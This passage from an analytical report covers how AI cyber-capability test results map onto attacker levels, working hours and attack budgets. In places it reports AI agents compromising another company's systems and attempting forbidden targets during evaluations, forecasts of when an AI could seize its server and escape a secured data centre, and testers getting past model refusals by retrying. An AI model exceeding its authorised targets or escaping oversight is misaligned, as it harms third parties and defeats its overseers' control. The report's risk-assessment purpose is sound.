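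Tests led by security experts match the Critical definition most closely. Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a machine running a hardened operating system.

These results are impressive, but OpenAI had to use judgement to decide whether they met its definition. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, and one browser and one operating system may not represent industrial controllers or bank servers. OpenAI's summary also describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step", which is less demanding than "without human intervention". The announcement does not explain how much direction the experts gave. If they chose which parts of the browser to attack,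 for example, the result would be better evidence of uplift for experts than of autonomy. AISI's Zero Energy results, which came three months later, are more relevant to the "without human intervention" condition because the models had only an objective and a hardened network.

OpenAI made the decision without comparing Astra to a human team of any size. It was deciding which safeguards the model required, and it did not need the comparison for that. The safeguards were meant for two kinds of attacker: malicious users and the model itself. OpenAI's agents had earlier compromised another company's systems during a hacking evaluation. In tests modelled on that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to access forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. RAND's levels describe operations that people plan and pay for, so they are a poor fit for attacks that a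 model carries out without being told to.

### How Reflection decided that Beam was not

Reflection, the developer of the open-weight model Beam, used a different standard and reached the opposite result in November 2026. It rated Beam's cyber risk as Limited, meaning that the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or add to the threats from comparable open-weight models. A Critical rating would require the model to contribute decisively to a severe attack on critical infrastructure, or to a broad weakening of defences, in a way that existing models could not, and Reflection does not name an attacker in either definition.

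The main evidence was the set of 50 challenges from Irregular, with a limit of 1,000 commands on each. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert challenge. The best models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50. Reflection concluded that Beam resembled a capable assistant for standard attacks and could not carry out a difficult intrusion from start to finish.

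That conclusion is reasonable, but the details are slightly odd. Reflection describes Beam as reliable on routine tasks, yet Beam did worse on the easy challenges than most of the other models, which solved all or nearly all of them. Beam also solved the second-highest number of hard challenges. RAND's levels are cumulative, so they don't allow for such an uneven profile.

Reflection acknowledges that it had not tuned the supporting software it used for security work, and that better software could raise the scores materially. It argues that Beam's scores fall too steeply on harder challenges for this to change the overall conclusion. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can build better software for it, and the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

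OpenAI's definition sets an absolute standard, while Reflection compares Beam with the models attackers can already download. The relative standard has a sensible basis, because a model no better than those models gives attackers little that is new. But it also means that the rating can stay the same while the danger grows. If every leading open-weight model solved all 50 challenges next year, a new model that did the same could still be rated Limited, even though defenders would face much more capable attackers.

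### Choosing the attacker before the test

To address gaps like these, Zhang proposes rating the attacker before testing. Five of the twelve developers whose policies he surveyed did not describe a cyber attacker at all. He considers two possible starting points for the ratings, RAND's levels and STIX, a standard format that security teams use to share information about threats. STIX grades an attacker's sophistication on a seven-step scale: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. The scale does not include headcounts or budgets, as RAND's levels do, and Zhang considers its grades better suited to labelling known attackers than to calibrating tests.

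He borrows the idea of rising sophistication but applies it to skill with AI. At the lowest tier, people type prompts into an existing service. At higher tiers, they run their own models, build automated systems around them, and eventually alter the weights. He rates hacking knowledge separately, which helps distinguish an experienced hacker who has only used a chatbot from a machine-learning engineer who has never broken into anything.

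RAND's lower levels translate fairly well into Zhang's tiers. An OC2 operation has one person, a budget within his $1,000–$50,000 tier, and several weeks, which roughly matches his tier of one week to one month. The translation loses information at the top levels because his longest time tier begins at six months and so includes both OC4's year and OC5's several years. His organisational tiers also draw on a classification of terrorist groups, which may not suit ransomware gangs.

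The choice of attacker affects even simple decisions, such as how many attempts to allow. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of producing a working exploit on each independent attempt. Its chance of at least one success is about 10% in five attempts (1 − 0.98⁵) and 87% in a hundred (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A hundred attempts might be realistic for a well-funded group testing exploits on its own copy of a browser, but much less so for someone attacking a live network, where an early failure could alert the defenders.

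### A cautious crosswalk to RAND's levels

None of these definitions gives an OC level for the attacker it is meant to cover, but some describe capabilities that suggest one. A model that regularly defeats SL2 defences would rank above most OC2 operations, and zero-day discovery is a rough sign of OC3 skill because defenders at RAND's SL3 have to plan for it. All entries in the last column below, and any others marked with an asterisk, are inferences.

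| Threshold | Attacker in the definition | Type of claim | Nearest OC level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | None | Volume and autonomy | Above OC2 if "reasonably hardened" means roughly SL2; no level if only the number of attacks rises |
| OpenAI Critical | None | Autonomy | At least OC3 in technical skill; other resources unknown |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | None | Uplift or autonomy* | Perhaps OC3 or higher in skill; starting level unknown |
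| Google DeepMind | None | Uplift, possibly volume* | None, because the definition concerns harm |
| Amazon | Moderately skilled person | Uplift | From OC1 or OC2 towards OC3 in skill |
| Microsoft Critical | Low-skilled person, or well-resourced expert | Uplift | Starting at OC1 or below for the first; OC3 or higher for the second |
| Magic | One person with undergraduate-level skill, three months and $1 million | Uplift* | OC1 in skill and headcount; OC3 in time and money |
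| Reflection Critical | None | Contribution to severe harm | None |

The inference about OpenAI's Critical threshold has the clearest practical consequence. A company with SL2 protection may have assumed that a lone professional would not have zero-days. That assumption would no longer be safe if the professional could use a model like Astra without its safeguards. She would still lack an OC3 group's staff, attack infrastructure and months of working time, so the company could not simply treat her as equivalent to one. She might also be unable to get access to the model, since OpenAI initially restricted Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

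## How can task results be converted into hours of skilled work?

RAND's levels and AI test results can both be expressed in working time. RAND describes an attacking operation partly by how many people work on it and for how long, and a tester can record how long a human expert needs for each task given to a model. If a model reliably finishes tasks that take an expert 20 hours, an analyst can ask which kinds of attacker have that much expert time available.

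### Estimating a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method that most later work follows. The paper comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and applies the method to 170 software and research tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours.

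They first had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, in more than 800 timed attempts that added up to 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that took one expert an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

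p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%.

The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. With natural logarithms, the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/β. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, so by that ratio its 80% horizon would be only 18 to 28 minutes. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, the 95% horizon on this curve is about 30 times shorter, which would be under four minutes for o3. An attacker who gets only one chance at a target needs a high success rate, but the researchers warn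 that they had too little data to measure horizons at such high rates with confidence.

One of the method's main authors clarified in a post from METR (2026) that a horizon measures the serial human labour a model can replace, meaning work in which one step follows another. People often misread it as the length of time a model can work unaided. The 15.4 hours that Help Net Security gave for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy are machine hours, so they cannot be used as a horizon.

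The human times also depend heavily on who does the work. Only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the method leaves the failures out of the average, so some professionals could not finish a task rated at eight hours in a day. Familiarity with the code also matters. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better. If the same ratios held for hacking, a network that takes an outside expert 20 hours to break into might take someone who already knew it between one and four.

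### AISI's cyber series

AISI applies this method to its hacking puzzles. According to its May 2026 publication *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It reports each model's 80% horizon with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. With that limit, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

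In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and leaving out any single model moves that figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

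By then, the test was nearly too easy to measure the newest models. AISI's longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. This kind of curve can't give a horizon unless the model fails some tasks, because the horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

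AISI keeps the cap partly for this reason and partly to compare models over time, but an attacker has no reason to observe it. On the two ranges it was using in early 2026, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that the operator needed no particular technical skill to get this benefit. The published horizons therefore underestimate what the same models could do for someone willing to pay for longer attempts.

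Two independent efforts found similar growth. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) recalled his earlier study of five hacking benchmarks, which found a doubling time of about five months. Lyptus Research worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at roughly three hours, with a budget of two million tokens.

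The horizons themselves agree much less well than their growth rates. Peters' study, from June 2025, gave the best models of the time a 50% horizon of six minutes, while o3, released two months earlier, had a horizon of 110 minutes on METR's software tasks. Peters allowed each model only one attempt, and hacking may be harder for models than ordinary programming. The estimates also depend on how the curve is fitted. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried other reasonable methods and found that most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, while many raised the 80% horizons. The results generally stayed within the original margins of error, but only because those margins were very wide.

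Kwa and colleagues are likewise more confident in the trend than in any particular model's time horizon. This is a problem for assigning a model to an attacker level, because the assignment depends on that model's horizon, not on the trend.

### The working hours in each attacker level

RAND does not publish person-hours for its levels, but they can be estimated from its reference teams. The table below assumes an eight-hour day, a 40-hour week and a working year of 1,800 hours, or 150 hours a month. It takes RAND's "several" to mean three to six, and OC5's unspecified "years" to mean two to five. The last column divides the total by AISI's estimate of 20 expert hours for The Last Ones.

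| Level | Reference team | Hours per person | Total person-hours | Compared with a 20-hour range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person for 3–6 days | 24–48 | 24–48 | 1–2 times |
| OC2 | One person for 3–6 weeks | 120–240 | 120–240 | 6–12 times |
| OC3, outside group | Ten people for 3–6 months | 450–900 | 4,500–9,000 | 225–450 times |
| OC4 | 100 people for a year | 1,800 | 180,000 | 9,000 times |
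| OC5 | 1,000 people for 2–5 years | 3,600–9,000 | 3.6–9 million | 180,000–450,000 times |

These assumptions could be somewhat different without changing the picture. Kwa and colleagues use 167 working hours a month, which would raise OC4 to about 200,000 hours. The gaps between levels are far larger than that. The total grows about fivefold from OC1 to OC2, then by a factor of roughly 20 to 50 at each later step. (An insider at OC3 has no place in the table, because her value to an attacker lies in her access and not in her hours.)

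AISI's longest puzzles and The Last Ones take fewer hours than even an OC1 operation, but those are hours of expert work, which an OC1 attacker cannot supply. Zero Energy has no estimate of expert hours, so it cannot be placed on the scale.

The table has two columns of hours because a horizon measures serial labour, while most of the work in the higher levels happens in parallel. The choice between them matters a lot. If a model has a horizon of 12 hours and horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, its successors would reach the 1,800 hours that each person works in an OC4 operation after about 34 months, but the operation's total of 180,000 hours only after about 65. This example illustrates the arithmetic but is a poor forecast, since nobody has measured the trend on tasks anywhere near that long.

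### The AI 2027 conversion

Dean made a complete attempt at this kind of conversion in April 2025. He started from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions. Its human baseline for each task is the first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team in the competition took. These times range from 2 minutes to 25 hours.

Dean then defined a "hacking horizon": the time T for which an AI can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top professional team of five people time T. The AI has to do this at no greater cost than paying the people. To get from Cybench scores to this horizon, he made two adjustments:

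- Competition puzzles are better specified than real hacking jobs. Dean therefore assumed that solving nearly all Cybench tasks of a given length corresponds to solving only half of the real tasks.
- Organisers make sure that their puzzles can be solved, whereas a real team may have to try several approaches before one works. He assumed a median of about five equally long approaches and divided the time by five.

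A model that solved even the 25-hour puzzles would thus have a hacking horizon of 25 ÷ 5 = 5 hours.

The last step converts the horizon into "top-hacker-equivalents", the number of top hackers the AI could replace over a given period. Dean multiplied the horizon by five, the number of people in the team, and divided by the length of the period. For a five-hour horizon and an eight-hour day, this gives 5 × 5 ÷ 8, or about 3 top hackers. He repeated the calculation for a period of 200 hours, roughly a working month.

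The table shows Dean's forecasts for the leading US company in the scenario. The last two columns, which are not part of his forecast, show the horizon multiplied by five people and how the result compares with the person-hours above.

| Forecast for | Cybench score | Hacking horizon | Top hackers, 8 hours | Top hackers, 200 hours | Person-hours | Level by hours alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
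| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | Under 1 | Under 1 | 0.8 | Below OC1 |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 1 | Under 1 | 4 | Below OC1 |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 3 | Under 1 | 25 | OC1 |
| April 2027 | None given | 24 hours | 15 | Under 1 | 120 | OC2 |
| August 2027 | None given | 400 hours | 250 | 10 | 2,000 | Between OC2 and OC3 |
| December 2027 | None given | 200,000 hours | 100,000 | 6,000 | 1 million | Between OC4 and OC5 |

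The forecast reaches OC1 at the end of 2026 and passes OC4 only a year later. The later part of the forecast has little to do with hacking tests. Once Cybench could no longer measure progress, Dean extrapolated the horizon from his forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research, assuming that hacking ability would rise with it. The last row therefore depends on a thousandfold speed-up of research by December 2027.

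The division by five in the earlier rows is also hard to justify from the reason Dean gives. Dead ends slow down human teams too, so a real task with the same core difficulty as a 25-hour puzzle might take people 125 hours. If a model could work through dead ends as well as people do, its horizon should arguably be longer than 25 hours, not shorter. Dividing makes sense if models cope much worse than people with open-ended work. There is some evidence that they do, since Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length. But the choice changes the result a lot. With a horizon of 5 hours, the model replaces 3 top hackers for a day, compared with 16 at 25 hours and 78 at 125 hours.

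A second problem is that Dean's arithmetic does not correct for a difference in success rates. The hacking horizon requires the AI to solve 50% of tasks, while top-hacker-equivalents require 95%. If success in hacking fell with task length as it did in METR's software tests, a five-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to about 10 minutes at 95%, and an estimate of three top hackers would shrink to a tenth of one. The true correction could be much smaller, because success may fall differently with task length for newer models, but some correction is clearly necessary.

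First-solve times are also an unreliable measure of how much work a five-person team did. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) notes that several hacking benchmarks use competition results as human baselines. These results cost less than hiring experts, but members of a competition team often work on different puzzles, and a team may leave a hard puzzle until the end. A 25-hour first solve could represent 125 hours of work by five people or a single evening's work by one of them. The fastest of many teams is also quicker than a typical expert, which makes every task look shorter than it would in a study like METR's.

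Some of the published numbers do not follow from the formula either. For the leading Chinese company in April 2027, Dean gives a horizon of 10 hours. The formula converts this to about 6 top hackers over eight hours, but his table lists 15.

Dean also links hacking horizons to RAND's scale more directly. In January 2025 he polled ten participants in a security forecasting session about an AI doing research inside an SL4 data centre, the level of protection that should stop most OC4 operations. Together they estimated that the AI could take control of its own server once its hacking horizon reached about 271 days, and could escape from the data centre at about 303 days. Dean treats both as roughly a year, or 3,000 hours. For a team of five, this comes to 15,000 person-hours, a twelfth of the 180,000-hour OC4 total in the table above. That looks low for a defence that is supposed to withstand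 OC4 operations, but an AI already running inside the data centre has an advantage over an outside attacker. Ten people's guesses are not enough to tell whether this advantage explains the gap or the estimate is too low.

### How the Cybench forecast turned out

Dean expected the best AI model to score 80% on Cybench in December 2025, and a reported result and a forecast suggest that he was close. In November 2025, Peters cited a score of about 80%, apparently on Cybench, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The prediction site Metaculus shows an estimate of 82.6% from nine forecasters for *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*

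It is harder to say whether these 80% figures are comparable. Dean's forecast concerned the best model at any company, released or not. The AI was allowed ten submissions per task, was told after each whether it was right, and could not cost more than a human doing the same work. Published tests use other rules. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), for example, used 39 of the 40 tasks described in *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), allowed three submissions, and averaged the results of three separate runs.

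Averaging over runs is much stricter than counting a task as solved if any run succeeds. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task in any run would average 50%, but over ten independent runs it would solve about 99.9% of tasks at least once (1 − 0.5¹⁰). A score of 80% under Dean's conditions could therefore be a weaker result than an average of 80%. Without a test that applied his conditions, we can say only that his forecast was roughly right.

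*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. For hacking, it gives no Cybench result, only a qualitative judgement that AI's ability to assist humans seemed very strong while its ability to hack alone was unclear.

Even a correct Cybench forecast would not confirm the rest of the conversion. Dean's horizon for the end of 2025 was 50 minutes for a team of five, or about four person-hours. Lyptus measured three hours for models released in early 2026, which is surprisingly close. But Lyptus measured success on test tasks against single experts, while Dean meant real hacking jobs, so the agreement may be partly luck.

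### Why hours of work do not simply add up

Both the person-hours table and Dean's formula treat all hours as interchangeable. Dean reasoned that larger teams include weaker members and lose some of the advantage of working in sequence, but gain from specialisation and parallel work, and he assumed that these effects roughly cancel out. That may be true for some jobs, such as checking a thousand servers for a known flaw, which ten people can do in about a tenth of the time that one person needs. But ten people cannot break into a locked-down network ten times as fast if each step depends on what the previous one revealed. Similarly, ten copies of an AI model with a 12-hour horizon get ten chances at a 12-hour task, but they are not equivalent to one model that can complete a 120-hour task.

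A week-long time horizon doesn't establish that a model could do a year's work one week at a time. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* finds some intuitive force in the idea of stringing weeks together, but points out that this requires success at real week-long tasks, which are very different from the test tasks used to measure a horizon.

Hacking tests give some support to this objection. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex found average success rates of 80% in vulnerability research and exploitation and 79% in simulated network attacks, but the model completed none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test. Neither did GPT-5.3-Codex, which Irregular found did worse when a task required prolonged coordination or quick decisions. Newer models have since finished AISI's ranges, so this weakness was not permanent. But at least one newer model still does relatively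 better on short tasks than on long ones. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short puzzles, but on ranges AISI found it comparable only to the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

Part of the gap comes from failures compounding over a chain of steps, as in The Last Ones. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would finish ten independent steps about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) and 32 steps less than once in a thousand attempts (0.8³² ≈ 0.08%). An 80% horizon that covers each step of an operation is therefore very weak evidence of whether the model could complete the whole operation.

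Retries can make such a chain much more likely to succeed. If the model can try each step twice, and the second try is independent of the first, its success rate per step rises to 96% (1 − 0.2²) and it finishes all 32 steps about 27% of the time. With three tries per step, it finishes about 77% of the time. This calculation assumes that the model can detect when a step has failed and that a failed try has no consequences. Both assumptions are more likely to hold in a range without active defenders than in a company whose security team might respond to the first failed attempt. An attacker with an 80% success rate per step could therefore be nearly harmless or quite dangerous, depending on how many mistakes the target allows.

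Extra time is also a poor substitute for expertise. Participants in RAND's human trial had eight hours and access to chatbots, yet Sperisen and colleagues report that even those with some background in security found the harder puzzles very difficult. A second day might have helped a few, but someone who doesn't recognise a vulnerability can look at it for a week without making progress.

AI models can gain the missing expertise quite suddenly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models scored near zero on its hardest tasks until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. These tasks require advanced or expert skill in finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. The scores are averages across several models, and the testers' software also changed, so the rise does not show how much any single model improved. Still, a planner who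 converted the mid-2025 results into hours and assumed steady progress would have badly underestimated what models could do by autumn.

The person-hours in RAND's higher levels also include work that no hacking test measures. An OC4 team of 100 includes specialists in human intelligence and physical operations, so some of its 180,000 hours go to recruiting an insider or getting into a building. Some of the year may also be spent waiting. Zhang notes that a patient attacker can wait for favourable conditions, scout the target, and recover and learn from failed attempts. A model may do a week of an expert's analysis overnight, but it would still have to wait for an administrator to log in or an employee to open a malicious email.

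## How can task results be converted into an attack budget?

RAND's levels limit money as well as people and time. An operation may spend up to $1,000 at OC1 and up to $10,000 at OC2. Testers increasingly publish what a model's attempts cost, and dollars are easier to compare than working hours because they can simply be added up. But a model completing an attack for $200 in a test doesn't show that any OC1 attacker can now carry out that attack, because the test run is only part of what an attack costs. Some attackers also pay far less than full price for their tools.

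### Expected cost per success

The basic quantity is the expected cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt, *c*, divided by the success rate, *p*:

E = c / p

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker needs an average of 1/*p* attempts to succeed once. If an attempt costs $50 and works one time in five, each success costs $250 on average.

Dividing the cost per run by the success rate makes a large difference on AISI's ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a range run of 100 million tokens at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US think tank IAPS, estimates that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to run, which would make the same run about $425. The first version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, or about $1,400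 per success. The newer version finished it in 6 of 10, or about $710 per success. Opus 4.6 was much cheaper per run, but its best run reached only step 22 of 32, so its cost per success can't be calculated.

These figures are rough because 3 successes in 10 could reflect a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, which would put the cost per success between $650 and $6,000. The lower end is within an OC1 budget, and the upper end would use more than half of an OC2 budget.

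An attacker with a fixed budget needs to know his chance of succeeding before the money runs out, which an average cost doesn't tell him. With $1,000 he can pay for two runs at $425 each, which at a 30% success rate gives him a 51% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7²). With $10,000 he can pay for 23 runs and is almost certain to succeed. So an OC1 attacker would have about an even chance of completing this attack, even though its expected cost is above his $1,000 limit.

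Failed attempts often cost more than successful ones, because a model that never finds a way in keeps going until it reaches the token limit. If a success costs *c*ₛ and a failure costs *c*f, the expected cost becomes:

E = cₛ + cf × (1 − p) / p

If a successful run costs $170, a failed run costs $500, and one run in ten succeeds, an attacker should expect to spend $4,670 per success. Dividing $170 by 10% gives only $1,700, because it assumes that failed runs also cost $170. The published cost of a successful run is therefore a poor guide to an attacker's budget unless nearly every run succeeds.

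### What Zero Energy cost

On Zero Energy, AISI's hardened company network, the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Help Net Security gives median costs of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which therefore need no correction for failures. Counting GPT-6 Astra's one interrupted run as a failure would raise its cost per success only to about $470. The small samples also matter less here, because the costs would rise only to $215 and $565 if the true success rates were 78% and 76%, about the lowest that fit the results.

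| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost of a run | $168 | $429 |
| Median length of a run | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Cost per hour of running | About $11 | About $10 |
| Solves for $1,000 (OC1 ceiling) | 5 | 2 |
| Solves for $10,000 (OC2 ceiling) | 59 | 23 |
| Human working time for the same money, at $100 an hour | 1.7 hours | 4.3 hours |

A median can hide a few expensive runs. If one of the 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs had cost $1,000 instead of $168, the median would barely have moved, but the average would have risen by about $70. The fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget. Diario TI reports that the dollar figures use OpenAI's public prices. They therefore include any profit or subsidy in those prices, and an attacker using a stolen account would pay nothing.

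Comparing these costs with wages requires assumptions about both pay and time, since nobody has timed human experts on Zero Energy. Suppose three security specialists, each costing $100 an hour, would need a 40-hour week. Their 120 hours would cost $12,000, about 71 times as much as the median GPT-6.2 Astra run and 28 times as much as the GPT-6 Astra run. If they finished in one eight-hour day, they would still cost $2,400. The model is cheaper under any plausible assumption, but the size of the saving is unknown.

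The Last Ones allows a better comparison. AISI estimates that it takes 20 hours of expert work, which would cost $2,000 at the same rate of $100 an hour. The first version of Mythos Preview cost about $1,400 per success. The saving in April 2026 was therefore modest, and because the sample was small, there may have been no saving.

At the assumed wage of $100 an hour, RAND's budget ceilings for OC1 and OC2 wouldn't cover even the lowest estimates of the work involved, 24 hours and 120 hours. The ceilings make more sense as limits on expenses for attackers whose own work is free or cheap. AI complicates this reading because it turns work into an expense. An attacker who uses a model instead of three specialists needs fewer people but spends slightly more, and a scale with separate entries for people and money has no obvious way to record that substitution.

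### Costs that the formula leaves out

The success rate on Zero Energy comes from repeated attacks on one network, whereas real targets vary. If a model could always break into half of all companies but never the other half, its average success rate would be 50%, and a ransomware gang that will take any victim could expect to pay for two attempts per break-in. But a spy who needs one particular company's files would either succeed on the first attempt or fail no matter how much they spent. Expected cost per success is therefore a better guide to opportunistic crime than to targeted espionage.

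An attacker also has to get around the safeguards that AISI switched off for its tests, or obtain a model without any. This can cost anywhere from almost nothing to far more than the tokens. AISI reports that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, mainly on reverse-engineering tasks, and the testers got past this by retrying those tasks a few times.

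The budget also has to cover the work of choosing the target, setting up servers that do not lead back to the attacker, and building the software that connects the model to its tools. Mathur quotes AISI's warning that an attacker would still have to obtain initial access and avoid or outpace the defenders. Paying a specialist $100 an hour to supervise a GPT-6.2 Astra run for two hours costs $200, which is already more than the model costs.

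The cost of checking a model's work is easy to overlook because the tests do the checking automatically. In the hacking puzzles and The Last Ones runs analysed in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the software showed the model whether it had succeeded. An attacker can check a stolen password by logging in with it. But if a model produces a list of 40 supposed vulnerabilities, he may need a skilled person to find out which are real, and the budget should include that person's time.

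Token prices change quickly. A 100-million-token run cost an estimated $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cheap runs are of little use if they fail, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI therefore also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so that cost per attempt equaled cost per success. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. The comparison also leaves out every task that the cheaper model could not solve reliably, which probably includes most of the tasks defenders worry about.

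The cost of an attack can fall even when token prices do not. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's successful runs cost substantially less than those of GPT-5.6 Sol at the same assumed price per token, so they must have used fewer tokens. Any dollar figure for an attack should therefore state the date and the model used.

### How success grows with the token budget

The formula treats *c* and *p* as fixed, but an attacker can choose how much to spend on each attempt, and the success rate depends on that choice. About 8% of the cyber tasks in AISI's study of token budgets were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Some needed 50 million, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

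How an attacker divides the money therefore matters. One run of 100 million tokens costs about as much as ten runs of 10 million. On The Last Ones, a strong model has a fair chance of finishing in the single long run, but has so far had no chance in the ten short ones. The study found that splitting a budget across separate attempts helped least on tasks with a persistent environment, such as software engineering. Network hacking is also such a task, because a model that restarts loses the machines it has already taken over.

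A single score can therefore be right for one attacker and wrong for another. The study's researchers argue that results at large budgets indicate what well-resourced attackers could achieve, while results at small budgets indicate what people with few resources could achieve. To apply this to RAND's ceilings, a tester could plot success against money spent and read the curve at $1,000 for OC1 and $10,000 for OC2, after subtracting what the attacker needs for servers and other expenses. AISI already plots results on The Last Ones against tokens used, and multiplying the tokens by their price would do most of the conversion to dollars.

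Such curves show diminishing returns to spending, at least for partial progress. On AISI's ranges, a tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by 59% at most, so the average budget per completed step rose at least sixfold. An attacker may still find this worthwhile, because a partial break-in is worth little to him and the last steps, which use more of the budget, get him the data.

The study also found that token use rises steeply with task length. Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cyber tasks from AISI, a task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a one-week task billions. A person's pay rises only in proportion to the time worked. At GPT-6.2 Astra's average price on Zero Energy, a one-hour task that used a million tokens would cost about $2.30, compared with $100 for the specialist. A one-week task that used a billion tokens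 would cost about $2,300, compared with $4,000 for the specialist, but the specialist would be cheaper if the task needed two billion.

This calculation is uncertain, because the one-week figure is probably an extrapolation and the newest models can use far fewer tokens than the pattern suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, for example, used only 73.1 million. The calculation is still a reason not to assume that a model 70 times cheaper than people on a short operation will be 70 times cheaper on a year-long one, and the long operations are those at OC4 and OC5.

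### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

The total cost of an attack may not show which part has become cheap. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues break an attack into phases and look for the expensive ones. They argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is a sudden fall in the cost of phases that used to be too expensive for most attackers.

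Their method is based on how economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a representative basket of goods. In place of goods, the researchers chose seven typical attack patterns, such as phishing, denial of service and zero-day attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They divide each pattern into the seven phases of a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin: scouting the target, preparing malicious code, delivering it, exploiting a flaw, installing a foothold, controlling it remotely, and acting on the goal.

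The researchers ask how much time, effort and knowledge a human attacker needs for each phase of an attack, and how hard the phase is to repeat against many targets. A phase where attackers face serious hurdles is a bottleneck. The researchers then design tests for the bottlenecks and measure how much a model reduces the time, effort and knowledge needed, for example by comparing its speed with a human baseline. They propose combining the measurements into a "cost differential score", possibly with more weight on common or critical attacks.

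Making one phase of an attack much cheaper may not bring the attack within reach of a lower RAND level. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $60,000 goes on finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit. A model that cuts the cost of this part by 99% brings the total down to $40,600. That is a big saving for a group that could already afford the attack, but the new total is still four times the OC2 ceiling, so a lone professional could not afford the attack unless other phases became cheaper too. If an attacker lacked the knowledge to complete a phase at any price, however, even a small reduction in its difficulty might enable him to complete it. Rodriguez and colleagues call the gain for less skilled attackers "capability uplift" and the gain in speed and scale "throughput uplift", which correspond roughly to the uplift and volume claims.

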